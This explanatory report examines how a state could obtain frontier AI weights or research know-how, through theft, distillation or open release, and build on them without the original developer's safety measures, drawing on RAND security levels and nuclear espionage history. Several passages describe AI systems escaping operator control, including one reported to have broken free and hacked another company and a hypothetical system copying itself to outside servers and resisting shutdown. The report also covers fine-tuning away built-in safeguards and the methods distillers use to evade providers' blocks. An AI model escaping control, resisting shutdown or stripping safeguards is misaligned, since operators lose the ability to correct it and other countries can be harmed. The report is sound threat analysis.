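# How frontier AI research could reach a rogue state that omits the original developers' safety measures

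## The scenario and the terms it rests on

Frontier AI developers are the companies and state projects whose models are among the most capable. In this scenario, one of them trains a powerful model and takes precautions with it, such as testing it, monitoring its use or holding it back from release. An isolated, desperate or hostile state obtains the model, or the research behind it, and secretly builds on it without those precautions. The resulting system begins to act against its operators' wishes, they fail to stop it, and the damage spreads beyond the country's borders. No one has recorded such an event.

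*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest published version of this scenario, and uses it to examine how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. In it, an American company has a model that can make long-term plans and speed up AI research. The company plans to pause for at least a few months because its safeguards are not ready, but a foreign power steals the model, probably with an insider's help, and uses it to create stronger systems. In one ending, the foreign power lacks proper safeguards and loses control of what it has built, while in the other it has them, keeps control and uses the system to attack other countries. Only the first ending fits the scenario in this report. Wasil and colleagues defend their assumptions as plausible, not certain. These include that AI could greatly accelerate AI research and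 that developers may be unable to control the goals of their systems.

### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers learned from data, not from rules that programmers wrote. These numbers are the model's weights, and training is the long process of adjusting them to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Security specialists single out the weights because, according to a definition that Wasil and colleagues quote, they are the product of all the computing, prepared data and technical refinements that went into training. In some cases, a thief could therefore use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to make.

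Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model, measured in operations or chips. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A state that could never have trained such a model might therefore still be able to run at least a few copies of it.

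The other thing worth taking is algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Barnett cites estimates that such progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the low figure and fewer than 30 at the high one. That range is too wide to support a forecast, but even the low end matters to a government with few chips. A recipient of insight alone must still train a model, whereas stolen weights are ready to use but become outdated as the frontier advances. Material can also spread without theft, through open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, and through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

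Developers take two kinds of safety measures. Built-in safety measures are trained into the model's weights, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Operational safety measures are things the developer's staff and systems do, such as testing a model before release, monitoring how people use it and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. Someone who copies the weights gets the built-in measures, at least at first, but not the operational ones. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), they can then remove the built-in measures and keep the model's full abilities, using a short round of extra training, known as fine-tuning, on relatively few examples.

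### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a malfunction and treats malicious use as a separate category. The difference is whether the operator gets what it wanted. If a government orders a system to steal money from a foreign bank and the system does so, that is malicious use. If the system also copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its operators try to shut it down, they have lost control of it, even though their original purpose was malicious.

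Sources differ on where misuse ends and loss of control begins. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define misuse broadly enough to include incautious actors who cause a catastrophe by accident, so a reckless state whose system escaped might count as both. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, includes model theft among the ways an AI agent can escape its developer's control. By that definition, a stolen model that obeys the thief perfectly would already be out of the first developer's control, but the rogue-state scenario concerns whether the new operators can control it.

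There is also more than one way to lose control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a gradual route, in which a society hands over so many decisions to automated systems that it can no longer take them back. Someone could also release a dangerous system on purpose, or people could lose control by accident, when AI systems that design their own successors move faster than anyone can supervise. The scenario is mostly about accidental loss of control. A government that deliberately released a system it could not recall would be a borderline case, since it would have chosen the release but not necessarily what came after.

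Limited failures of this kind have already happened, at a company rather than in a secret state project. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that a system trained to probe for digital vulnerabilities broke free of human control and hacked another company. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AI has now broken into other people's systems and broken out of containment, but that full escape is still hypothetical. "Rogue" in these titles describes the software, not the kind of government involved.

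### The label "rogue state"

The term "rogue state" comes from US foreign policy. Frakes's *Rogue States* traces the idea from the early Reagan years to the aftermath of the Gulf War, when anticommunism was ceasing to be the organizing principle of American security policy. President Reagan spoke of "outlaw states" in July 1985. Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, developed the concept in a 1994 article and applied it to Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya. Officials used "rogue," "outlaw" and "backlash" states almost interchangeably, according to *Post–cold War Policy* from American Foreign Relations.

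The Clinton administration replaced the phrase "rogue states" with "states of concern" in June 2000, and specialists welcomed the change. Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, thought the phrase had always been of doubtful analytical use and served mainly to win support for policies against the countries it stigmatized. O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, pointed out that no objective criteria had ever defined it. Lake's own test was a "chronic inability to engage constructively with the outside world," which depends heavily on the judgment of the person applying it. O'Sullivan also thought the label did practical harm because it implied that these countries were beyond rehabilitation and pushed Washington toward isolating them all, though their governments had little in common. Litwak, in *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy*, called the policy politically selective and noted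 that America's main allies had rejected it. Critics have since applied the phrase to the United States itself.

The term survived anyway, and in recent years American politicians and think tanks have applied it to Venezuela and Russia as well as to the older targets. The closest thing to an official list is the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism. After Syria's removal in August 2026, only Iran, Cuba and North Korea remain on it, as the news outlet NOTUS reported in *U.S. Removes Syria From State Sponsor of Terrorism List*. But that list reflects a judgment about terrorism, so it is a poor guide to how a government would run an AI laboratory.

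In this report, a "rogue" state is one willing to take AI risks that others declined. The scenario also requires that the state can get hold of the research. It doesn't depend on whether the government sponsors terrorism or abuses its citizens. Isolation and sanctions may affect a government's motives, and they certainly affect its supply of chips. But a sanctioned government could still be cautious, and a respectable one could take these risks under enough pressure. Much of the evidence on how frontier methods spread comes from well-funded Chinese AI companies, whose situation is different, so we can infer little directly from it about what an isolated state could do.

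### Who has made the argument

The general worry goes back at least to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper gave the rapid spread of models as one of three reasons for regulating frontier AI, because people can get around a model's safeguards once it has spread. It framed this as a problem for public safety regulators.

Barnett and Scher explicitly warn of powerful AI reaching "terrorists and rogue states," both because such actors might misuse it and because its spread raises the risk of losing control of AI. The second concern is largely about the number of actors involved. If a model can help with AI research, its spread lets more actors do frontier development, which makes it harder to arrange a pause that all of them would have to join. This would be true even if every newcomer were as careful as the original developer. Barnett and Scher work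 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier development, so they naturally emphasize the difficulty of pausing.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives more attention to what happens after a leak. Unlike a stolen weapon design, a leaked AI system could go on improving. Thieves could use it to build more powerful systems without a talented team of human researchers, which an isolated country is likely to lack. Clymer and colleagues tie this danger to a threshold at which AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. They call the mechanisms speculative and allow that AI may never cross the threshold. Their definition permits up to 100 times the compute that leading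 developers use for training, so an AI could cross the threshold and still be of limited use to a country short of chips. They add that the spread of AI might do some good, by strengthening defenses against misuse and reducing the concentration of power.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers every other state. They use this to argue for deterrence through threats of sabotage. However, they have in mind a great power in a race. Rogue actors appear in their paper mainly as people who would use AI to make bioweapons or attack infrastructure, so applying the loss-of-control argument to a weaker, isolated government requires an extra step of reasoning.

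AI safety researchers have also pointed out in online discussions that most technical work on keeping AI under control assumes an operator who wants to do so and will take at least basic precautions. No comparable plan exists for models in the hands of people who take none. The best-known version of this complaint is about open-weight models, not theft by governments. One reply is that careful developers will probably have stronger systems and can use them to defend against the careless ones. That seems right, but it depends on the careful developers keeping their lead and on defense being feasible against whatever the other side's system does.

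### The chain of conditions

For the scenario to happen, a state must get access to the material, be able to build something dangerous with it, and leave out safety measures that would have mattered. The system must then escape its operators' control, the project must stay secret long enough that outsiders do not step in, and the harm must reach other countries. The probability of the scenario is the product of the probabilities of these conditions, if each is estimated assuming the earlier ones hold.

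The numbers below are invented. They describe one imaginary state over ten years and show only how the arithmetic behaves.

| Condition | Made-up probability, given the conditions above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights or know-how | 50% | 50% |
| Ability to build on them | 20% | 10% |
| Important safety measures omitted | 60% | 6% |
| Control lost | 20% | 1.2% |
| Project still secret | 70% | 0.84% |
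| Serious harm abroad | 50% | 0.42% |

No single entry looks far-fetched, but the product of all the entries is about 1 in 240. Halving any entry halves the product, so a measure that works on one link lowers the product as much as an equally strong measure on another.

The chance of omitted safety applies to a project that has already stolen a model and is in a hurry, but someone could easily estimate it for AI projects in general. If that mistake cut the third entry to 30% and the fourth to 10%, the total would fall to about 0.1%, a quarter of the earlier figure. The chain includes secrecy because it takes away other governments' chance to intervene. But a project that everyone knew about could also fail, so the product understates the overall danger by leaving out such cases.

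The total also grows with the number of actors. If five states each had an independent 0.42% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 2.1%, and with twenty it would be about 8.1%. Real states' chances would not be independent, because a single public leak could give all twenty the same model on the same day. Suppose such a leak has a 50% chance of happening and is the only route to access, while the remaining entries stay as they are. The overall probability is then slightly lower, at 7.8%, but a catastrophe can happen only if there is a leak, in which case its probability is about 15.5%.

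## Theft of model weights and research know-how

To begin, a state in this scenario needs another developer's work, and it could steal either a finished model's weights or the know-how for building such a model. Weights are one large file, which a developer can keep on a few closely watched servers. Know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and sometimes a single sentence is enough to reveal it.

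### Why know-how is harder to guard

Much of the protection for model weights comes from their size, because large files take longer to steal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, limits how quickly data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, as it explains in *Activating ASL3 Protections*. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to copy out, giving the company that long to notice. Two pages of research notes would take about four thousandths of a second, so the limit would not protect them.

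Algorithmic insights vary greatly in size. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which is simple enough that an eavesdropper could pick up the idea from a phone call or a chat at a party. A custom training system, by contrast, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The researchers saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so protecting a few obvious secrets may not be enough.

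The same insight, such as a training recipe, may also be in the code, in an internal document and in its inventors' heads, and a company has to protect all three. Some insights can spread without theft. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, its rivals know that the approach works and can try to reproduce it.

A stolen insight, unlike a stolen model, can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to make the model more useful. Anyone who had stolen the technique before its publication could have applied it to each new model they built. Doing so takes chips, data and engineers, which an isolated state may lack. Such a state could still sell the insight to a better-equipped country or use it to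 fill a particular gap. Weights also reveal some of the methods used to create them, so a state that steals a model gets a little of the know-how as well.

### The five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, introduced the scale commonly used to measure these defenses. The scale has five levels, each corresponding to a class of attacker that a company at that level should be able to stop.

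| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups and many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state support |
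| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state support |

The attackers' budget rises only tenfold between level 3 and level 4. The bigger change is government backing, which can provide legal cover, intercepted communications and human spies. The most capable countries can run more than 100 level 4 operations each year, so a developer doesn't have to be anyone's top priority to face one. RAND hedges even its definition of level 5, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the attacks in question.

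A poor and isolated government might well be able to mount a level 4 operation, and North Korea is the obvious candidate. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which is 150 times the budget in the table. American prosecutors have also brought cases over North Koreans who took remote jobs at US companies under false identities. Stealing money differs from stealing a closely guarded model, but these cases suggest that sanctions may not prevent a country from mounting such an operation.

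Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, kept the five classes of attacker and wrote a parallel set of levels for insights. They identified 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain an insight. Most came from the work on weights, but they added six, mainly because people can pass on an insight in conversation, which is impractical with a terabyte of numbers.

Twenty specialists in AI and security, half of them consulted at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, assessed how feasible each route was. They rated several routes as feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. These routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. For example, a former employee may keep talking about old work, or someone may say too much at a conference. The specialists repeatedly named human spying as their greatest worry, and technical controls alone do little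 against it.

They also raised the newer problem that a company's own AI tools, which may have broad access to its code, could reveal restricted material to employees who aren't allowed to see it. All of these ratings are expert opinion rather than counts of actual thefts, and the paper warns that its list of routes is incomplete.

### Compartments and their price

To protect insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets so that each person learns only the part their job requires. This limits how much any one person can leak. Suppose instead, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 employees know everything and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 63%, and that leak could contain everything.

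If the company splits its know-how into ten equal compartments of 100 people each, the chance of at least one leak is still about 63%, but any particular compartment has only about a 10% chance of leaking. On average, about a tenth of the know-how gets out each year instead of nearly two-thirds. Compartments therefore do far more to limit how much leaks than to prevent leaks. A foreign intelligence service that chose its targets deliberately would get more than these figures suggest, because they are based on random leaks.

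At level 2, compartmentalization is an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At level 3, the company defines formal compartments and keeps a list of who may enter each one. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy working in one cannot read the material in another. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is awkward for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

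The upper levels would change how employees live as well as how they work. At level 4, staff could not bring their own devices into secure research areas and could work remotely only from approved places. They would have to report certain relationships, obey strict rules on foreign travel and follow company policy on social media use. Two people would need to be present for access to the most sensitive insights. At level 5, remote work on protected insights would end, and some staff might live on site. The rules would stay in force even if an emergency took down critical systems.

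Suitable buildings and security-cleared staff can take years to arrange, and companies might need a government's help to get them. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, warned that dozens of data center sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary standard.

The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed that the highest levels of security would be expensive, but disagreed about when a secret was valuable enough to justify them. Those with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that companies needed soundproofing and electronic shielding, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered these measures essential.

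A company can also choose different security levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. That would be a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it would leave know-how as the easier target. Stolen know-how would help a state with plenty of chips more than one with few.

### Where the leading developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 for protecting model weights. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully" at level 3 and well below what they would need against China. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays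 the report, which Reuters could not independently verify.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders may miss weaknesses as well as undisclosed defenses. The objection matters less for state attackers, because Anthropic has admitted that it cannot reliably stop the most capable of them.

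Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic listed ten controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights, but it redacted caveats on six of them. It also said that no frontier developer could stop such insiders or states, although it cannot inspect its rivals' systems, and the outside reviewers could not inspect Anthropic's.

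An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in the critical post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, covered state programs that attack many targets with familiar methods but left out insiders working for a state. A rogue state might use either approach. Existing defenses might stop a broad, unoriginal attack, but they were not meant to catch an employee the state had recruited.

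Anthropic also expects preventing theft to get harder, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. It is adding computing capacity from outside providers whose security varies, and attackers are gaining better AI tools faster than defenders are improving. Theft also becomes more attractive as companies close off other ways to acquire a model's abilities, such as distillation.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to. Mehta (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that the measures Rosen recommends, such as isolating systems from outside networks, could slow AI development. A company that fears falling behind its competitors therefore has a reason to delay them.

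### Break-ins and leaks so far

In 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did so as part of a bug-hunting program, in which outsiders look for security flaws and report them (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Their success is evidence that a small team with a commercial AI model can get past some of a leading developer's defenses. Access to a company's systems does not by itself give an intruder its model weights, which may have further protection.

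The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told their staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Other companies may have made similar decisions, so the public record probably understates how much know-how has leaked.

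In another incident, contractors at data-labeling companies gained unauthorized use of Anthropic's models without obtaining the weights. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed the route the same day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That ended the contractors' access, but it would not have stopped someone who had stolen the weights from using the model.

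Model weights have leaked, but in the best-known cases the developers had already given the files to outsiders. Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about two weeks. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither model was the most capable of its day, and no government has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights.

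### What the courts have punished

The clearest prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerned know-how. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train and run large AI models in its data centers, and he had ties to technology companies in China. Level 3 is supposed to protect against employees like Ding, who had legitimate access to valuable material. His case is weak evidence of what an isolated state could do with stolen know-how, because the companies that stood to benefit were in China, which has many engineers and a large chip industry.

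Earlier cases involved self-driving cars, which also rely on AI, and the penalties were lighter. Anthony Levandowski, another former Google engineer, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret and received an 18-month sentence. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving it. Xiaolang Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing secrets from Apple's car project and received a 120-day sentence.

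One case involves Iran, which Washington has long called a rogue state. In February 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three Silicon Valley engineers, accusing them of stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies and transferring some of the material to Iran. The secrets concerned the security of mobile processors, so they would not have helped much with building a language model. A court had yet to test the charges, but if prosecutors are right, people inside major technology companies have already passed secrets to a sanctioned state.

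The threat of prison may discourage some employees from stealing secrets, but punishing them does not recover what they took. The threat also has little effect on anyone who has moved to a country that will not extradite them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands home to Pakistan in the 1970s. He was already running Pakistan's uranium enrichment program when a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction on procedural grounds.

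### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The best-documented examples of governments stealing strategic technology involve nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, and David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on information independently of Fuchs. The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, closely followed the American design.

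General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded him to allow freer discussion inside the laboratory because the scientists could not solve the problem otherwise. Los Alamos built a bomb quickly, but spies working there helped the Soviet Union build one quickly too. AI companies would face the same choice between restricting information and letting researchers talk freely at the higher security levels.

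Historians disagree about how much time spies saved the Soviet atomic bomb project. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them by 1951 or 1952, roughly two or three years later than it did. In 1951, a US congressional committee had estimated that the spies saved at least 18 months, and many later estimates fall between one and two years.

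The time saved was limited partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief in charge of the Soviet program, distrusted the intelligence, so scientists had to check it themselves. More important, even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium ore, build reactors and extract plutonium. Soviet teams also found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in occupied Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, reportedly thought this stockpile had brought forward the first production reactor by about a year. By that estimate, the time it saved was a large fraction of the time saved by espionage.

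The Soviet Union also had excellent physicists and could direct enormous resources to the project. Its second bomb design, tested in 1951, was lighter and more powerful than the copy, so the spies sped up a program that would have succeeded anyway. Stolen know-how might save an isolated state with few AI researchers less time, or none at all.

### The Khan network

Khan's case is closer to the rogue-state scenario because the stolen technology spread from the first thief to other countries. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment consortium. He returned to Pakistan in late 1975 with centrifuge designs and, just as usefully, knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

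From 1987 onward, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to other governments. Their customers had very different results:

| Buyer | What it obtained | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Drawings and sample parts from 1987, with more components in the 1990s | Announced its first enriched uranium in April 2006, about 19 years after the first deal |
| Libya | Some complete centrifuges, many parts and a weapon design, from 1997 onward | Gave up the program in December 2003 without a working enrichment plant |
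| North Korea | Nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf | Showed a visiting American scientist a plant in 2010 that it said held 2,000 centrifuges |

Libya bought the most complete package but got the least from it. It had few people who could have turned the equipment into a working plant. North Korea already had a nuclear program with experienced engineers, and by 2010 it had built a large facility whose full extent outsiders had not known. Iran took almost two decades to succeed. A government's own engineers appear to have mattered at least as much as what it bought.

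The network also showed how hard it is to recover stolen information. After it collapsed, investigators found designs for a compact warhead on computers belonging to its members. Because the files were electronic, nobody could be sure how many copies existed or who had them. A developer whose weights were stolen would have the same problem, even if police caught the thief.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

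The nuclear cases are a better guide to stolen AI know-how than to stolen weights. A training method is of limited use without chips, just as a bomb design is of limited use without fissile material. Stolen weights are closer to a finished product. Neither the Soviet Union nor Khan's customers received anything they could simply switch on, so the years they needed may greatly overstate how long a thief would take to use a stolen model.

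AI secrets lose their value much faster than nuclear secrets. Iran was still using a centrifuge design from the 1970s in 2006, and the bomb that Fuchs described would still work today. A stolen AI model could fall behind the frontier within a year. A state that wanted to stay near the frontier would have to keep stealing, which would give its victims more chances to catch it. But even an older model could be dangerous, or useful enough to help build a better one.

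Model weights are much easier to copy than nuclear technology. A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network relied on workshops and shipping companies in several countries, and an intercepted shipment of centrifuge parts helped expose it in 2003. Weights can be copied and sent without workshops or cargo ships, and each recipient can pass them on while keeping its own copy. Running many copies still requires physical chips, which inspectors might find more easily than the weights.

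A lack of expertise may be less of an obstacle for a state that steals a capable AI model than it was for Libya with its centrifuges, because the model can explain AI, write code and help with research. How much this would make up for a shortage of human experts is uncertain and depends on which model the state steals.

The nuclear cases are least informative about loss of control. Soviet engineers copied a bomb that the Americans had already tested, and the copy worked as they expected. If a state retrained a stolen AI model, the model's behavior would change, and the original developer's tests might no longer predict it.

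## Copying through model outputs and open release

A state can acquire much of a frontier model's ability without breaking into the developer's servers. It can send the model questions, as paying customers do, and train its own model on the answers. Or it can wait for a company to publish a comparable model and download that. Server security does little to prevent the first route and nothing to prevent the second. Almost all the evidence about both routes concerns Chinese companies, which have far more chips, money and engineers than an isolated state would.

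### How distillation works

In distillation, the copier gathers prompts in areas where its own model is weak, such as programming, and sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher." It filters out bad answers, for example by running code to check that it works. It then trains its own model, the "student," to produce the remaining answers in response to the same prompts.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Write q(v) for the probability that the student gives to token v, and w for the token that the teacher actually wrote. A copier who has only the teacher's answers adjusts the student to make this quantity small, added up over every step of every answer:

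−log q(w)

A copier who can also see the teacher's probabilities, p(v), can use a fuller objective, in which the sum runs over the whole vocabulary at each step:

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

Suppose the teacher model gives "so" a 60% chance of coming next, "therefore" 30% and "thus" 10%. A copier with the probabilities sees all three, while one with only the text sees a single word, perhaps "therefore," and learns nothing about the other two. If the teacher generated the next word many times from the same point, the share of each word would approach its probability. The text therefore gives the same information with more noise, and a copier can partly make up for the missing probabilities by asking the teacher more questions.

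Outside copiers usually get only the teacher model's text, through an API, a connection that lets software send prompts to a model and receive answers. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out that APIs do not expose the information that the original distillation technique needs. He prefers the term "training on synthetic data" for today's practice. Many developers also hide the step-by-step reasoning that their models produce before answering, because it makes especially good training material. OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of using tricks to extract that reasoning from OpenAI's models.

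Anyone who obtains a model's weights, through theft or open release, can compute all of its probabilities and read all of its reasoning. This makes the fuller kind of distillation possible, although it is simplest when the new model shares the original's vocabulary.

A stronger model can also help without being imitated. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes copiers who use one to remove errors and duplicates from their own data. They can also use it to grade the student model during reinforcement learning, in which the student is rewarded for solving problems. A short program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether the student has correctly translated a large piece of software into another programming language.

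### The American accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to CNAS.

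On April 23, 2026, the White House issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), which accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems." The administration planned to share information about these attempts with American companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

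Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser who issued the memorandum, wrote that the copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported. He also argued that their gains might not last as companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

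In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration also defended open-weight models, and that Kratsios praised "legitimate" distillation as a way to make smaller and more efficient models. The administration's complaint is about unauthorized access and scale, since American companies routinely distill their own models.

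The most detailed official accusation came on September 8, in a joint cybersecurity advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. They wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

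The agencies also said that the companies gained access by buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among developers, and using "transfer stations," gray-market services that forward prompts and hide their origin. If a provider blocked one path, software switched to another. The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they learned with each other, and subtly change the answers they gave suspected copiers so that the answers would be less useful as training data.

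The agencies' only claim about Beijing's role was that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness," which is much weaker than saying the government ordered them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* said China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

The advisory's timeline contains at least one error. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they said DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, according to the research institute Epoch AI. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 soon afterward. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, and their broad accusation may well be right.

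The next day, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral and common technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the U.S. government acted against Chinese companies.

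Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but that China's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). In an earlier response about Moonshot, the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that companies in both countries commonly distill, according to its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CyberScoop's report on the advisory included no comment from the six companies.

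### How much the copying helps

Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. Olmo 3, an open American model, was trained on about 20 billion tokens at the stage where a model learns to imitate good answers. Lambert thought the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model.

CNAS makes a similar comparison with DeepSeek's R1, which used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens at that stage. But CNAS divides the total evenly among the three companies, and DeepSeek had only about 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's rates, DeepSeek's share would be between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, less than R1's data set. Lambert expected that amount to make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model. Anthropic could count only the use it detected on its own models, so the true volume may be much higher.

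CNAS bases its view that distillation matters a great deal mainly on the companies' behavior. They compete in a harsh market and put real effort into these campaigns, so the campaigns presumably help them. CNAS also notes that China has a less developed industry for producing expert training data, which would leave its AI companies more dependent on American models for it. This is reasonable evidence that distillation is worth what the companies spend on it, but they spend little, so it is only weak evidence of how far behind they would be without distillation.

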